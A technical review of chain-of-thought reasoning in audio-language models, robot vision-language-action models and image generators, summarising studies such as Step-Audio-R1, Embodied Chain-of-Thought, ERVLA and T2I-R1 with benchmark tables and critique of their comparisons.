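Audio-language models have much the same design as vision-language models. *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the company StepFun. Its encoder turns each second of sound into 25 lists of numbers, an adaptor halves that to 12.5, and a language model with 32 billion parameters takes the result and the question as input. A ten-second clip takes up 125 positions in that input.

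Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, distinguish three kinds of information in a recording: the words, the way someone says them (intonation, stress, emotion), and background sounds and events. A transcript is enough to solve a logic puzzle read aloud, but it does not help identify an instrument. It can also mislead about a speaker's mood, since a sarcastic "that's just great" looks like praise when written down. *When Text Misleads* (2026) covers dialogues where the transcript can support a plausible answer that the voice contradicts.

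### Prompting without training

The first study of chain-of-thought prompting for these models was *Audio-CoT*, by Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025). They gave Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMAU, a benchmark on speech, music and other sounds, and tried three kinds of prompt. One included worked examples, one added "Let's think step by step", and one had the model describe the recording before reasoning. These are the results, in percent:

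| Prompt | Sound | Music | Speech | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.96 | 55.09 | 50.75 | 55.60 |
| Worked examples | 61.56 | 55.99 | 53.45 | 57.00 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 61.86 | 56.29 | 55.26 | 57.80 |
| Description first | 59.16 | 55.69 | 54.05 | 56.30 |

The best prompt added 22 correct answers, of which 15 were about speech, 4 about music and 3 about other sounds. About 70% of the questions test reasoning, and the rest test extracting information. On the reasoning questions, the number of correct answers fell by one for music and rose by one for other sounds, so the whole net gain came from speech.

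All of these effects are small compared with that of scoring. Using GPT-4o-mini to tidy up the model's replies had already raised the baseline from 48.8% to 55.6%, about three times the gain from the best prompt. Voting over five chains added at most another half a point.

The prompts helped on easy and medium questions but not on hard ones, and they sometimes lowered accuracy. Ma and colleagues suggest that the chains confused the model. In the 2022 text experiments, chain-of-thought prompting helped most on harder problems, which were hard because they took more steps. A question about a recording can also be hard because the sound is difficult to recognise.

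Some later models gain more clearly from prompting. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports clear improvements for several, including GPT-4o-audio, on MMAR, a benchmark designed to require deeper reasoning about sound.

### Reasoning about the lyrics instead of the music

By late 2025, several groups had found that audio models did worse the longer they reasoned. Tian and colleagues argue that the models were reasoning from words instead of sound. For example, a model explaining why a song is melancholy would cite sad lyrics instead of the minor key and falling melody. They call this "textual surrogate reasoning" and blame the training data, because developers had taught audio models to reason using chains of thought from text-only models.

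To correct this, they first trained Step-Audio-R1 on a mixture of text reasoning and audio tasks, then repeated a loop:

1. Select questions that depend on acoustic features such as timbre, rhythm or pitch.
2. Have the current model write several chains for each question.
3. Keep the chains that mention such features, are coherent and reach the correct answer where one is known.
4. Fine-tune the model on those chains, along with text problems to preserve its existing skills.
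5. Apply reinforcement learning on both audio and text questions.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers chose questions that the model answered correctly in three to six of eight attempts. Questions it always failed were often unanswerable, such as those asking for a car's make from the sound of its engine. Expanding the audio set to 200,000 unfiltered questions brought no improvement.

The reward for an audio question, with chain $r$, answer $a$ and correct answer $a^*$, was

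$$R(r, a) = 0.8 \cdot \mathbb{1}(a = a^*) + 0.2 \cdot \mathbb{1}(r \text{ contains reasoning})$$

Without the second term, chains shrank during training from about 3,000 tokens to below 1,500. With it, they stayed between 2,300 and 2,800 tokens, and accuracy on MMAU was 77.7% instead of 76.5%. Tian and colleagues take this as evidence that extended reasoning helps with sound. But the difference is small, and the experiment compared longer chains with shorter ones without testing direct answers. The two versions also ended with similar rewards, so much of the extra text may have been unnecessary.

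The filter in step 3 can also accept a chain that mentions acoustic features but gets them wrong. In one printed example, the model writes "taps foot" before estimating a song's tempo at around 72 beats per minute.

### Spoken puzzles, music and other sounds

Tian and colleagues conclude that reasoning transfers to sound when it is properly grounded. Their evidence includes a comparison with StepFun's previous model, Step-Audio 2:

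| Benchmark | What it tests | Step-Audio 2 | Step-Audio-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | Spoken logic puzzles | 59.1 | 98.7 |
| Spoken MQA | Spoken mathematics | 88.8 | 95.2 |
| MMSU | Understanding speech, including its manner | 64.3 | 75.9 |
| Wild Speech | Spoken conversation | 51.1 | 70.6 |
| MMAU | Speech, music and other sounds | 78.0 | 77.7 |

The gain of almost 40 points on logic puzzles shows that a model can apply verbal reasoning to a problem it receives as speech. A good transcript would contain everything needed to solve those puzzles. The score fell slightly on MMAU, the only benchmark here with a large share of music and other non-speech sounds.

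The comparison doesn't establish whether the chain of thought helped or hurt, because the two models had the same pre-training but different later training. Step-Audio-R1's later training included mathematics and code. A direct test would run Step-Audio-R1 with and without its reasoning.

An outside retest found a similar divide. Mao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Scaling Fails*, tested Step-Audio-R1 alongside Omni-R1, a model about a quarter of its size that was trained to answer directly:

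| Model | MMAU: speech / music / sound | MMAR: speech / music / sound |
|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-R1 | 74.5 / 61.7 / 73.0 | 77.9 / 45.6 / 57.6 |
| Omni-R1 | 66.1 / 74.3 / 73.6 | 64.3 / 51.5 / 67.3 |

Step-Audio-R1 was well ahead on speech and behind on everything else. Its overall MMAU score in this test was 69.7%, 8 points below StepFun's figure, perhaps because the two groups used different versions of the benchmark. An updated model, Step-Audio-R1.1, reached 72.5% on MMAU's music questions but still only 45.2% on MMAR's.

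### Training with and without chains

In a better-matched comparison, Mao and colleagues used each of three reinforcement-learning methods to train two versions of the same base model, rewarding direct answers in one and written reasoning in the other. On MMAU, direct answers did better with two methods and about equally well with the third.

MMAU, however, is an imperfect test of listening. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Omni-R1's developers found that a model could answer many of MMAU's questions from the text alone. Training on text without audio even improved the scores.

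*Audio-DeepThinker*, by He, Li and colleagues (2026), provides the best evidence that training a model to reason in a chain can help it with music. They started from Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, which answers without a chain, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and chains that resembled a reference. Another model wrote each reference chain from a detailed description of the recording. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.0% on MMAR and from 77.8% to 78.5% on MMAU. On MMAR's music questions, it rose from 57.3% to 64.1%, which is about 14 more correct answers.

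The content of the chains seems to have mattered. After the first stage of training, the model scored 70.5% on MMAR when the reward covered only the answer and its format, and 73.1% when it also covered the chain's similarity to the reference and its consistency with the answer. But He and colleagues didn't train a direct-answer version on the same roughly 69,000 questions, so the full gain reflects both the chains and the training. Accuracy also fell from 52.8% to 46.0% on MMSU's reasoning questions about the manner of speech. The base model's "Thinking" version, which writes chains, scored about 2 points below the Instruct version on both MMAR and MMAU.

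Kong, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Flamingo Sound-CoT Technical Report*, tried to ground the reasoning chains in the audio. A text model split each question into smaller ones, and an audio model answered those from the recording. After fine-tuning on 1.24 million chains, most of them about everyday sounds, a 3-billion-parameter model could tell similar sounds apart with 82.5% accuracy, up from 41.5%. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 88.9%.

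These gains also include the effect of practice on the many similar classification problems in the new training data. On 150 common-sense questions about sounds, the smaller model improved by 12 points on the yes-no questions and 22 on the multiple-choice ones, while the larger model got one more question wrong in each group. Neither model's performance changed significantly on speech or music.

Kong and colleagues then checked 300 outputs by hand. The larger model's answer followed from its chain in 89% of yes-no questions and 82% of multiple-choice ones, compared with 78% and 71% for the smaller model. In 20% of its yes-no replies, the smaller model produced a wrong chain but gave a correct answer that did not follow from it. Its accuracy on yes-no questions was 84%, although only 62% of its chains were correct.

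An answer can also follow faithfully from a false description of a recording. When *Beyond Accuracy* inserted mentions of invented sounds, such as rain and thunder, into a chain, reasoning models often changed their answers. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) points out that tests like this show whether the answer depends on the chain, but not whether the chain accurately describes the recording.

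### Pitch, loudness and duration

If chains mainly help with inference, they should do little for basic hearing. In *SonicBench*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,400 two-choice questions on twelve properties of sound, such as which of two clips is louder. They made the differences obvious to people, who scored 91%. The best model scored 72%, and about half the models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

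Three of the models could run with reasoning on or off, and only MiMo-Audio improved noticeably with it on. Part of that improvement came from counting questions, where the model had chosen option A more than 90% of the time without reasoning. One duration question was whether a clip lasted longer than 2.4 seconds. In its chain of thought, MiMo-Audio described listening to the clip and timing it at about 2.5 seconds, then correctly concluded that 2.5 is more than 2.4. But the measurement was wrong, so the model answered incorrectly, as it had without reasoning.

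As with images, the missing information had often reached the model. Sun and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of eight audio encoders. The classifiers averaged at least 60% for every encoder, while most of the complete models containing those encoders scored around 50%.

Thinking helps more when a question about sound has an intermediate step. In *Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions* (2026), thinking versions of several models scored about 3 points higher than their non-thinking versions on tasks that needed only recognition, and about 12 points higher on tasks with two stages.

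Reasoning may also become less grounded in the recording as chains get longer. Mao and colleagues measured the share of sound events mentioned in a chain that were real, relevant and properly used. In four open models, both this share and accuracy fell as chains got longer, while two commercial models showed no such decline. Length may not be the cause, since models probably write longer chains for difficult recordings. The measure also relies on descriptions by Gemini-3-Pro, which can be wrong about what a recording contains.

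They then trained Qwen2.5-Omni to describe the relevant sounds, reason in steps and review its work. The share of sound events it used properly doubled, from 31.7% to 63.5%, but accuracy on MMAR rose only from 55.2% to 60.3%. Training in the same format with a simple reward for correct answers had already raised accuracy to 57.5%, so better descriptions account for only part of the gain.

Some of the benefit of chain-of-thought reasoning may not require words. *Continuous Audio Thinking for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) gives a model a block of internal positions to organise acoustic information before it replies. This improved three models and took less time than writing out a chain of thought.

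### Changing the recording between steps

A model can also go back to the sound itself, much as a vision-language model can crop a photograph. In *Thinking with Sound*, by Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), a model alternates between written reasoning and audio tools, which can reduce noise, enhance the recording, normalise it or analyse it. The method needs no training. They tested it on recognising emotions in dialogue, using both the original recordings and 1,000 that they had distorted with noise, echo, or changes in pitch or speed. Each cell gives accuracy without the method, then with it:

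| Model | Original recordings | Distorted recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 50.2% → 51.4% | 27.4% → 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 47.7% → 49.2% | 12.4% → 49.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 48.3% → 49.8% | 18.7% → 50.2% |
| Voxtral-3B | 45.0% → 45.4% | 30.1% → 41.4% |
| Voxtral-24B | 51.6% → 53.1% | 24.6% → 49.5% |

The gains were at most 1.6 points on the original recordings and 11 to 37 points on the distorted ones, so the method mostly compensated for the distortion. Removing only the noise-reduction tools reduced Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's 36.6-point gain by 15.8 points. That model's starting score of 12.4% is below the 14% expected from guessing among seven emotions, so it may often have failed to give a usable answer.

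Xiong and colleagues don't report accuracy for a text chain without tools, or for a model that answers directly after the same tools have cleaned up every recording. Their results therefore show that cleaning up a bad recording helps, but not how much the model gains by reasoning about which tool to use.

Acoustic tools can also help check the claims in a chain. In *Multi-Source Evidence Fusion for Audio Question Answering*, Olev and Alumäe (2026) had a text-only reasoning model compare observations from two audio models with the output of 25 acoustic tools, which they ranked by reliability. Their system came first in its track of the Interspeech 2026 Audio Reasoning Challenge, which scored chains on accuracy, logic and completeness.

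## Reasoning before a robot acts

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs motor commands, then does so again a moment later from a new image. In SayCan, the 2022 planning task, the model only had to name actions from a list.

Most of these models begin as vision-language models, which researchers fine-tune on recordings of people steering robots. The open model OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, divides the range of each motor value into 256 bins and gives each bin a token, so it can predict movements the way it predicts words. Each command takes seven tokens, which encode the hand's change in position and rotation and the state of the gripper.

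### Why a prompt is not enough

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why "think step by step" does little for such a model. The small language models inside these systems reason poorly from a prompt alone, and a plan such as "pick up the carrot" doesn't include the location of the carrot or the robot's hand. Fine-tuning on robot data alone also left OpenVLA unable to answer ordinary conversational questions, so it would probably not produce any reasoning in response to the instruction.

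Prompting large general-purpose models to reason before acting has mixed results. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Opus had to reason before choosing each action. Their scores on perception and planning rose, but they succeeded less often at precise actions such as alignment and navigation.

### From a plan to a motor command

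Zawalski and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model to write a fixed chain before every command, a method they call Embodied Chain-of-Thought. One of their printed examples is about putting a carrot in a red bowl:

1. **Task:** The model restates the instruction.
2. **Plan:** It lists the stages, which are to move to the carrot, grasp it, move to the bowl and release it.
3. **Sub-task:** It notes that the robot has already grasped the carrot, so the current stage is moving to the bowl.
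4. **Movement:** The bowl is to the right of the robot, so the model writes "move right".
5. **Gripper:** It gives the gripper's position in the image, in pixels.
6. **Objects:** It names the objects in view and gives the coordinates of a box around each.
7. **Action:** It outputs the seven motor tokens.

Because each token depends only on earlier ones, the gripper and object positions can influence the motor command that follows them but not the plan or the written movement, which come before them.

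To train the model, Zawalski and colleagues needed a chain for each of more than 2.5 million moments in BridgeData V2, a set of 60,000 demonstrations with one type of robot arm. Writing the chains by hand was impractical, so they used other programs. A vision-language model described each scene, and an object detector drew boxes around the objects in the description. To label each movement, they matched the robot's record of where its arm went over the next four time steps to one of 729 stock phrases. Two more vision programs helped to locate the gripper. Google's Gemini 1.0 then used the instruction, the scene description and the movements to write the plan, the current sub-task and short explanations. The whole process took seven days.

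The movement label roughly describes what the demonstrator did next. The model predicts this easier version of the motor command first.

### Success rates and speed

The comparison used the same base model and the same demonstrations, with and without chains. Each version made 314 attempts on a real robot, some with the camera in its usual place and some from a new angle:

| Model | Familiar view | New view |
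|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 44% | 30% |
| Sub-task reasoning only | 48% | 48% |
| Full embodied chain | 66% | 64% |

From the familiar view, planning in words alone added only 4 points, and most of the gain came with the steps about movement and position. The full chain also beat RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter model trained on more robot data, which scored 47% and 48%.

The reasoning chain helped most on unfamiliar requests. From the familiar view, success at putting "the edible object" in a bowl rose from 25% to 88%, and success at moving a mushroom to an object missing from the training data rose from 10% to 100%. Two of the four familiar tasks didn't improve. Success at putting a mushroom in a tall cup fell from 80% to 30%. Each task had only a handful of attempts, so the averages are more reliable than these individual results.

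Correcting the chain changed what the robot did. On three of the hardest tasks, where the model had succeeded 32% of the time, a person could interrupt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall", and ChatGPT rewrote the chain to match. This raised success by 48 points, more than the same help did for the models without chains. Because the correct information came from outside the model, as in an oracle condition, the result shows only that the model can act on a good chain, and leaves open whether it can write one.

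OpenVLA's ability to write reasoning chains partly carried over to other robots. After further training on data of which only about 13% had chains, all from one type of arm, it wrote plausible chains for other types of robot. But in a simulation of one of those robots, the chains had more mistakes and did not raise the success rate.

The main drawback is delay, because a full chain raises the output for each command from 7 tokens to about 350. Zawalski and colleagues reduced the delay by keeping the higher-level steps fixed for five commands at a time, which made the robot 24% faster. Running two copies of the model, one to update the plan and one to act, made it 40% faster but doubled the computation. Neither change lowered success in a small test of 25 attempts.

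### Three explanations for the gain

Unlike the plain model, the model with chains had also trained on labels from Gemini and the object detector. Its advantage could come from learning those labels, writing them out as it acts, or both. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, designed experiments to separate three possible explanations.

If reasoning labels improve the model's internal representations, training on them should help even when the robot acts without writing anything. Chen and colleagues tested this in three ways. One model first learned to write reasoning, then learned to act. Another learned both at once, from separate examples. A third, trained with a method called reasoning dropout, saw full chains with the reasoning removed from some examples, so it learned to act with or without it.

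Reasoning might instead make the actions easier to learn, like a curriculum that starts with simple exercises. To test this, Chen and colleagues supplied the reasoning as input during training, without teaching the model to produce it, and removed it when the robot acted.

The remaining possibility was that a longer output helps by giving the model more computation. An experiment tested this by replacing the reasoning with 100 to 300 empty tokens.

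They tested all the versions on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and the most promising ones on a real robot:

| Training | Writes reasoning when acting | LIBERO-90 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Full chain | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Reasoning dropout | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning first, then actions | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning and actions in separate examples | No | 69.3% | – |
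| Reasoning supplied as input | No | 70.3% | – |
| Empty tokens | No | 63.4–63.9% | – |

In simulation, the model trained with dropout kept nearly all of the gain without writing out any reasoning. Each version made 13,500 attempts, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Better representations therefore account for most of the benefit in simulation, and there is also some support for the curriculum explanation.

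Empty tokens lowered success, which fits the serial-computation account. This suggests that extra length doesn't help, but it leaves open whether written results do.

Writing out the reasoning mattered more on the real robot, where the full chain scored 17 points higher than dropout. With dropout, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Writing out the object position or movement might prevent these mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest that LIBERO's plans and objects vary so little that a model can memorise the reasoning, whereas the real tasks were more diverse.

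The model that learned reasoning first came within 8 points of the full chain, and with 111 attempts per version, that gap could be due to chance. It did better than the full chain on several unfamiliar objects, but it never succeeded when told to reach for an unfamiliar object such as a wrench. The full chain succeeded in two thirds of its attempts at that task.

On a consumer graphics card, the faster methods from Chen and colleagues produce more than 3 commands a second, while the full chain produces 0.3–0.5, so the speed-up is closer to ninefold than the threefold they report. Their baseline of 1–1.2 commands a second came from running the full chain with optimised software on a data-centre chip, whereas the faster methods ran with ordinary software on the consumer card.

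### Useful labels and noisy ones

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), from Xiaomi Robotics, Tsinghua University and others, examines which parts of the chain are worth learning. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B with different labels on VLABench, a difficult set of simulated tasks. They also repeated the experiment after first training the model on BridgeData V2, with and without dropout. The table gives the change in success, in percentage points, compared with using no reasoning labels:

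| Labels | VLABench only | Bridge first | Bridge first, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Current sub-task | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Movement in words | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Future path of the gripper | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Current gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Object boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| All labels | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

Labels describing motion helped, but goals and sub-tasks helped little on their own. Zawalski and colleagues also found only a small gain from sub-task reasoning alone.

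Object boxes became harmful when the model first trained on Bridge. VLABench is a simulation, so its labels are close to exact, but the Bridge labels came from automatic tools. A detector may place a box differently in two nearly identical frames, so the model learns to give different answers for the same scene. The researchers call this "CoT contamination". Label noise may not fully explain the harm from gripper positions, though, because the future path helped and comes from the same kind of position data.

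In this study, dropout blanked the reasoning in half of the training examples, so the model could not rely on the text to choose an action. This removed most of the damage and preserved the benefit of the motion labels.

Training on more reasoning chains did not improve a model that writes its reasoning before acting. Training it first on the Bridge dataset raised most of its scores slightly, but training it first on four robot datasets left it 1.6 to 3.6 points lower on every test than with no such training. The researchers attribute the drop to errors in the written reasoning, which carry over into the action. They don't report results for training on the same four datasets without chains, so mixing different robots could account for part of the drop.

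The effect also depended on the starting model. With chain-of-thought reasoning, PaliGemma-2-3B fell from 26.8% to 15.4% on VLABench's standard tasks, while the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 24.8% to 40.8%. Chains of thought had also lowered the accuracy of small language models in 2022.

The researchers' final model, ERVLA, trains on reasoning with dropout and normally acts without writing any out. It scored 86.9% on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting and layout of the LIBERO tasks. The same design scored 70.8% when trained without reasoning labels. An extra training task about predicting actions also mattered, since removing it lowered the score even further, to 61.9%.

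### Whether to call it a chain-of-thought gain

ERVLA's 16-point gain comes from training on chains of thought, but the robot doesn't produce one when it acts, so the gain is better described as coming from extra training labels. The same applies to part of the original result for Embodied Chain-of-Thought. In the real-robot test by Chen and colleagues, the full chain added 27 points, but learning the reasoning beforehand added 19 of those without any writing at run time. That leaves about 8 points for the chain itself, or 17 if the dropout model is the baseline.

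*π0.5* (2025), which introduces a household robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, reports a similar pattern. Given a request such as "clean the bedroom", the model first names a sub-task, such as picking up a pillow, and then acts on it. This approach worked best. The second-best version had learned to predict sub-tasks in training but skipped that step when acting, and it still did better than a version in which a human expert chose the sub-tasks. A version trained without sub-tasks did significantly worse, and using GPT-4 as the planner without training it for the task gave the worst results.

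Reasoning at run time did help in other experiments. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that turning on the thinking mode of Google's robot model brought a "sizable improvement" on long tasks such as sorting clothes by colour. The model had the same weights with thinking on or off, so training can't explain the difference, although a model trained to think may be at a disadvantage when it has to act without thinking.

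Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, found that how a model produces the action matters too. When a model wrote the chain and the motor values one token after another, its success on the standard LIBERO tasks fell from 85.5% to 81.3%, and each command took four times as long. They then built a model that writes its reasoning token by token but outputs all the motor values at once, and trained it by reinforcement learning to complete tasks. It succeeded 97.0% of the time, compared with 93.8% for the same design trained and run without chains.

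That 3-point difference again combines the effects of training and run-time reasoning. To separate them, Yin and colleagues changed how the simulated robot's joints could move, which lowered the model's success by 24.4 points. When they also hid the chain from the model as it acted, the loss grew to 27.7 points. Under those conditions, the chain therefore added about 3 points at run time, or perhaps less, since hiding text that a model was trained with can disrupt it in other ways.

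A robot can also improve without its reasoning improving. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) tested a driving model on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned a path closer to an expert driver's even when a human judge found its written reasoning unchanged or worse.

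## Reasoning before drawing an image

As with robots, a written plan is useful to an image generator only if the system can turn it into something that isn't text. Researchers use "chain of thought" to mean a plan that the model writes before drawing, the sequence of image tokens that make up the picture, or a cycle in which the model draws, criticises the result and draws again. The written plan is the closest to the written chains of thought introduced in 2022.

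### When the prompt leaves something out

Suppose a user asks for a picture of the flower that farmers grow in the country where Amsterdam is. The prompt doesn't name the flower, so a generator that goes straight from words to picture may draw the wrong thing. A model that writes out its reasoning first can work out that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands, where farmers grow tulips. The word "tulip" then becomes part of the text that guides the drawing.

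In *T2I-R1*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use this example to compare the unified model Janus-Pro with a version they trained to plan. Janus-Pro fails when it draws directly, while the trained version names the tulip in its plan and draws one. Like naming Paris before describing the climate of France's capital, naming the tulip first links facts that the model may know only separately.

WISE is a set of 1,000 prompts that require this kind of knowledge about culture, time, space and science. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025), which introduces BAGEL, reports that the model's score rose from 52 to 70 out of 100 when it wrote a plan before drawing. The gain was largest for cultural knowledge (44 to 76) and smallest for space (68 to 75). BAGEL has a built-in planning mode, so this doesn't test the effect of an instruction alone, but the weights are the same with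 the mode on or off. Planning also raised BAGEL's score on 350 image-editing requests that called for reasoning, from 44.9 to 55.3.

In *ThinkGen*, Jiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a system to write instructions that suit its image generator. A version of Qwen3-VL reasons about the request and writes a final instruction, and a diffusion model draws from that instruction without using the earlier reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the language model wrote eight instructions for each prompt. The diffusion model drew all eight from the same starting noise, so that differences in the images' scores came from the instructions.

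With thinking off, the system scored 55 on WISE before this stage of training and 54 after it. The trained system scored 76 with thinking on, so the training helped only when the model wrote a plan. The comparison omits the earlier system with thinking on, so it doesn't show how much a prompt alone could achieve.

### When the prompt already describes the picture

Jiao and colleagues also tested both systems on prompts that leave little or nothing to infer. Each cell gives the score out of 100 with thinking off, then on:

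| Benchmark | What the prompt gives | BAGEL | ThinkGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | A description that requires outside knowledge | 52 → 70 | 55 → 76 |
| GenEval | Objects, numbers, colours and positions | 82 → 79 | 88 → 89 |
| DPG-Bench | A long description | 85.1 → 83.5 | 85.1 → 85.9 |
| CVTG | Exact words to write in the picture | 35 → 11 | 80 → 84 |

On the last three benchmarks, planning raised ThinkGen's scores slightly and lowered BAGEL's. BAGEL's scores fell most on writing exact words, perhaps because the plan surrounded those words with other text. Its score on GenEval's questions about position fell from 64 to 52.

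When a separate language model rewrote the GenEval prompts, BAGEL's overall score rose from 82 to 88 and its position score from 64 to 78. Expanding a prompt therefore isn't harmful in itself, and BAGEL's own plans seem to have been the wrong kind of text for its image generator. ThinkGen's training was designed to prevent this problem.

Many plans for simple requests add only decorative details. For the prompt "A photo of a dog", a plan in *ReasonGen-R1* (2025) describes warm sunlight, smooth fur and a blurred background. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) concludes that the drawbacks of explicit reasoning often outweigh its benefits when a prompt is familiar or purely aesthetic.

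A correct plan can also fail to change the picture. In *Improving Chain-of-Thought Efficiency for Autoregressive Image Generation*, Gu, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked Jiang's trained model for a couch on the right of a chicken. The prompt already stated the position, so the plan could only repeat it. The plan also added orange feathers and chrome legs, but the picture got the positions wrong.

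Commercial image generators may plan even when the user doesn't ask for it. Gu and colleagues include OpenAI's DALL-E 3 among the systems that use a language model to expand a request before drawing. A "direct" picture from such a system may therefore still have involved planning.

### Image tokens as steps

Models such as Janus-Pro generate an image by predicting a sequence of image tokens. *Can We Generate Images with CoT?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats this sequence as a chain of thought, because it produces partial pictures that another model can check along the way.

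Generating image tokens is only loosely comparable to written reasoning. In a word problem, the steps come before the answer, whereas the image tokens are the answer. A model of this type can't draw without them, so there is no direct-answer baseline.

Checking the steps was also less useful than it can be in mathematics. Guo and colleagues had the generator Show-o draw several candidates for each prompt and used a second model to choose among them. Judging the finished pictures helped considerably, but judging every stage barely helped because the early pictures were too blurry to assess and the later ones looked much alike.

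They then built a judge that assesses a picture only once it is clear enough and drops unpromising candidates. Together with further training of the generator, this raised Show-o's GenEval score by 24%. As with a vote over 40 chains, the improved system gets many attempts while the baseline gets one, and the gain also includes the effect of training.

Jiang and colleagues tried to improve the image tokens and the written plan separately. They trained Janus-Pro by reinforcement learning, rewarding pictures that scored well with several other models, including an object detector and a model of human preferences. These are the results, with benchmark scores out of 100. The last column measures how much pictures vary, with higher numbers meaning more variety:

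| What the training improved | Colour | Shape | Cultural knowledge | Science | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 63.6 | 35.3 | 30.0 | 34.7 | 7.0 |
| Written plan | 80.8 | 56.8 | 49.0 | 43.7 | 8.2 |
| Image tokens | 77.5 | 58.5 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 6.3 |
| Both | 81.3 | 58.5 | 56.0 | 46.3 | 8.2 |

The colour and shape scores come from T2I-CompBench, whose prompts name the objects and their properties. Training only the image tokens worked about as well there as training the plan. On cultural knowledge from WISE, it added only 5 points, while training the plan added 19, evidently because better drawing can't replace a missing fact.

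The T2I-CompBench gains partly reflect training on similar prompts. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *IV-CoT* that the training used prompts from the benchmark's own training set. On GenEval, they list the trained model at 79 and Janus-Pro at 78, which shows little sign of a general improvement on prompts that state everything the image should contain.

### Prompting a frozen generator

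Alekseeva, Kalafatovich and Lee (2026) tested what prompting can do without training either of the two models they used, in *Tree-of-Thoughts Reasoning for Text-to-Image In-Context Learning*. SEED-LLaMA saw a few captioned pictures, such as a sheep in a gym and a sheep underwater, followed by the word "beach". It had to infer that the next picture should show a sheep on a beach, then write a prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

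Each of the 300 test items had two requirements, one for what should stay the same and one for what should change. The pictures met 50.8% of the requirements when SEED-LLaMA wrote the prompt directly and 54.7% when it first wrote a chain of thought. Scores varied so much from item to item that this 4-point gain could be due to chance. When 21 people judged both requirements together, they preferred the picture made with a chain of thought 18.8% of the time and the one made without it 15.7% of the time.

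They preferred a third version the rest of the time. It planned the scene, the visible change, the coherence of the picture and the layout in turn, considering alternatives at each stage, and met 77.5% of the requirements. Considering alternatives may not have helped, since in a separate test a version with a branch width of one met 88.3% of the requirements, the same as versions with widths of two and five. The fixed stages and the rules for cleaning up the final prompt more likely explain the improvement, which suggests that the structure of a plan can matter more than simply having one.

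### Inferring what to draw from pictures

*Thinking in Pictures* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RIG-Bench, a stricter test that doesn't describe the image to be drawn. Each of its 2,000 items shows one or more pictures, and the model has to infer the answer and draw it. For example, it might see a shape before and after a rotation, then have to apply the same change to another shape. The instruction never states the rule. Other items involve mazes, missing cells in a pattern, chemical reactions and the next moment in a scene.

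A version of Gemini marked the drawings out of 100, with 65% of the mark for correct reasoning and the rest for image quality and structure. Its marks agreed fairly well with those of human raters. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Image, scored 64.6, and the best open model, FLUX.2, scored 31.3. In a small pilot, people answered 92.9% of items correctly.

To find out where the models failed, Liu and colleagues ran the same 200 items under four conditions. The system answered in text, drew directly, drew after receiving its own text answer, or drew after receiving a correct answer (an oracle condition). In two of the systems, Qwen3.5 wrote the answer and a separate image generator drew the image.

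| System | Text answer | Direct drawing | From own answer | From correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 41.3 | 33.6 | 39.7 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3.5 with Emu3.5 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 46.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.5 with Qwen-Image-Edit | 49.9 | 37.3 | 36.4 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 52.7 | 59.1 | 66.5 | 64.0 |

The text answers had their own marking scheme, so that column isn't directly comparable with the others. The drawing scores also aren't comparable with those from the full benchmark, where BAGEL scored only 16.7.

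Writing the answer first raised the drawing score by 6.1 points for BAGEL, 7.4 for Gemini and 13.4 for Emu3.5 paired with Qwen3.5. The score for Qwen-Image-Edit, also paired with Qwen3.5, fell by 0.9, effectively no change. Both paired generators received the same plans from Qwen3.5, so the difference between them comes from how well each could use a plan. Even a correct answer raised Qwen-Image-Edit's score by only 1.8 points, which could be chance, compared with 19.3 for Emu3.5.

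BAGEL and Gemini are better evidence that a model's own reasoning in words can improve its results, because they wrote their own answers. Emu3.5 used an answer from Qwen3.5, so its larger gain includes any benefit from Qwen3.5 working out what Emu3.5 couldn't.

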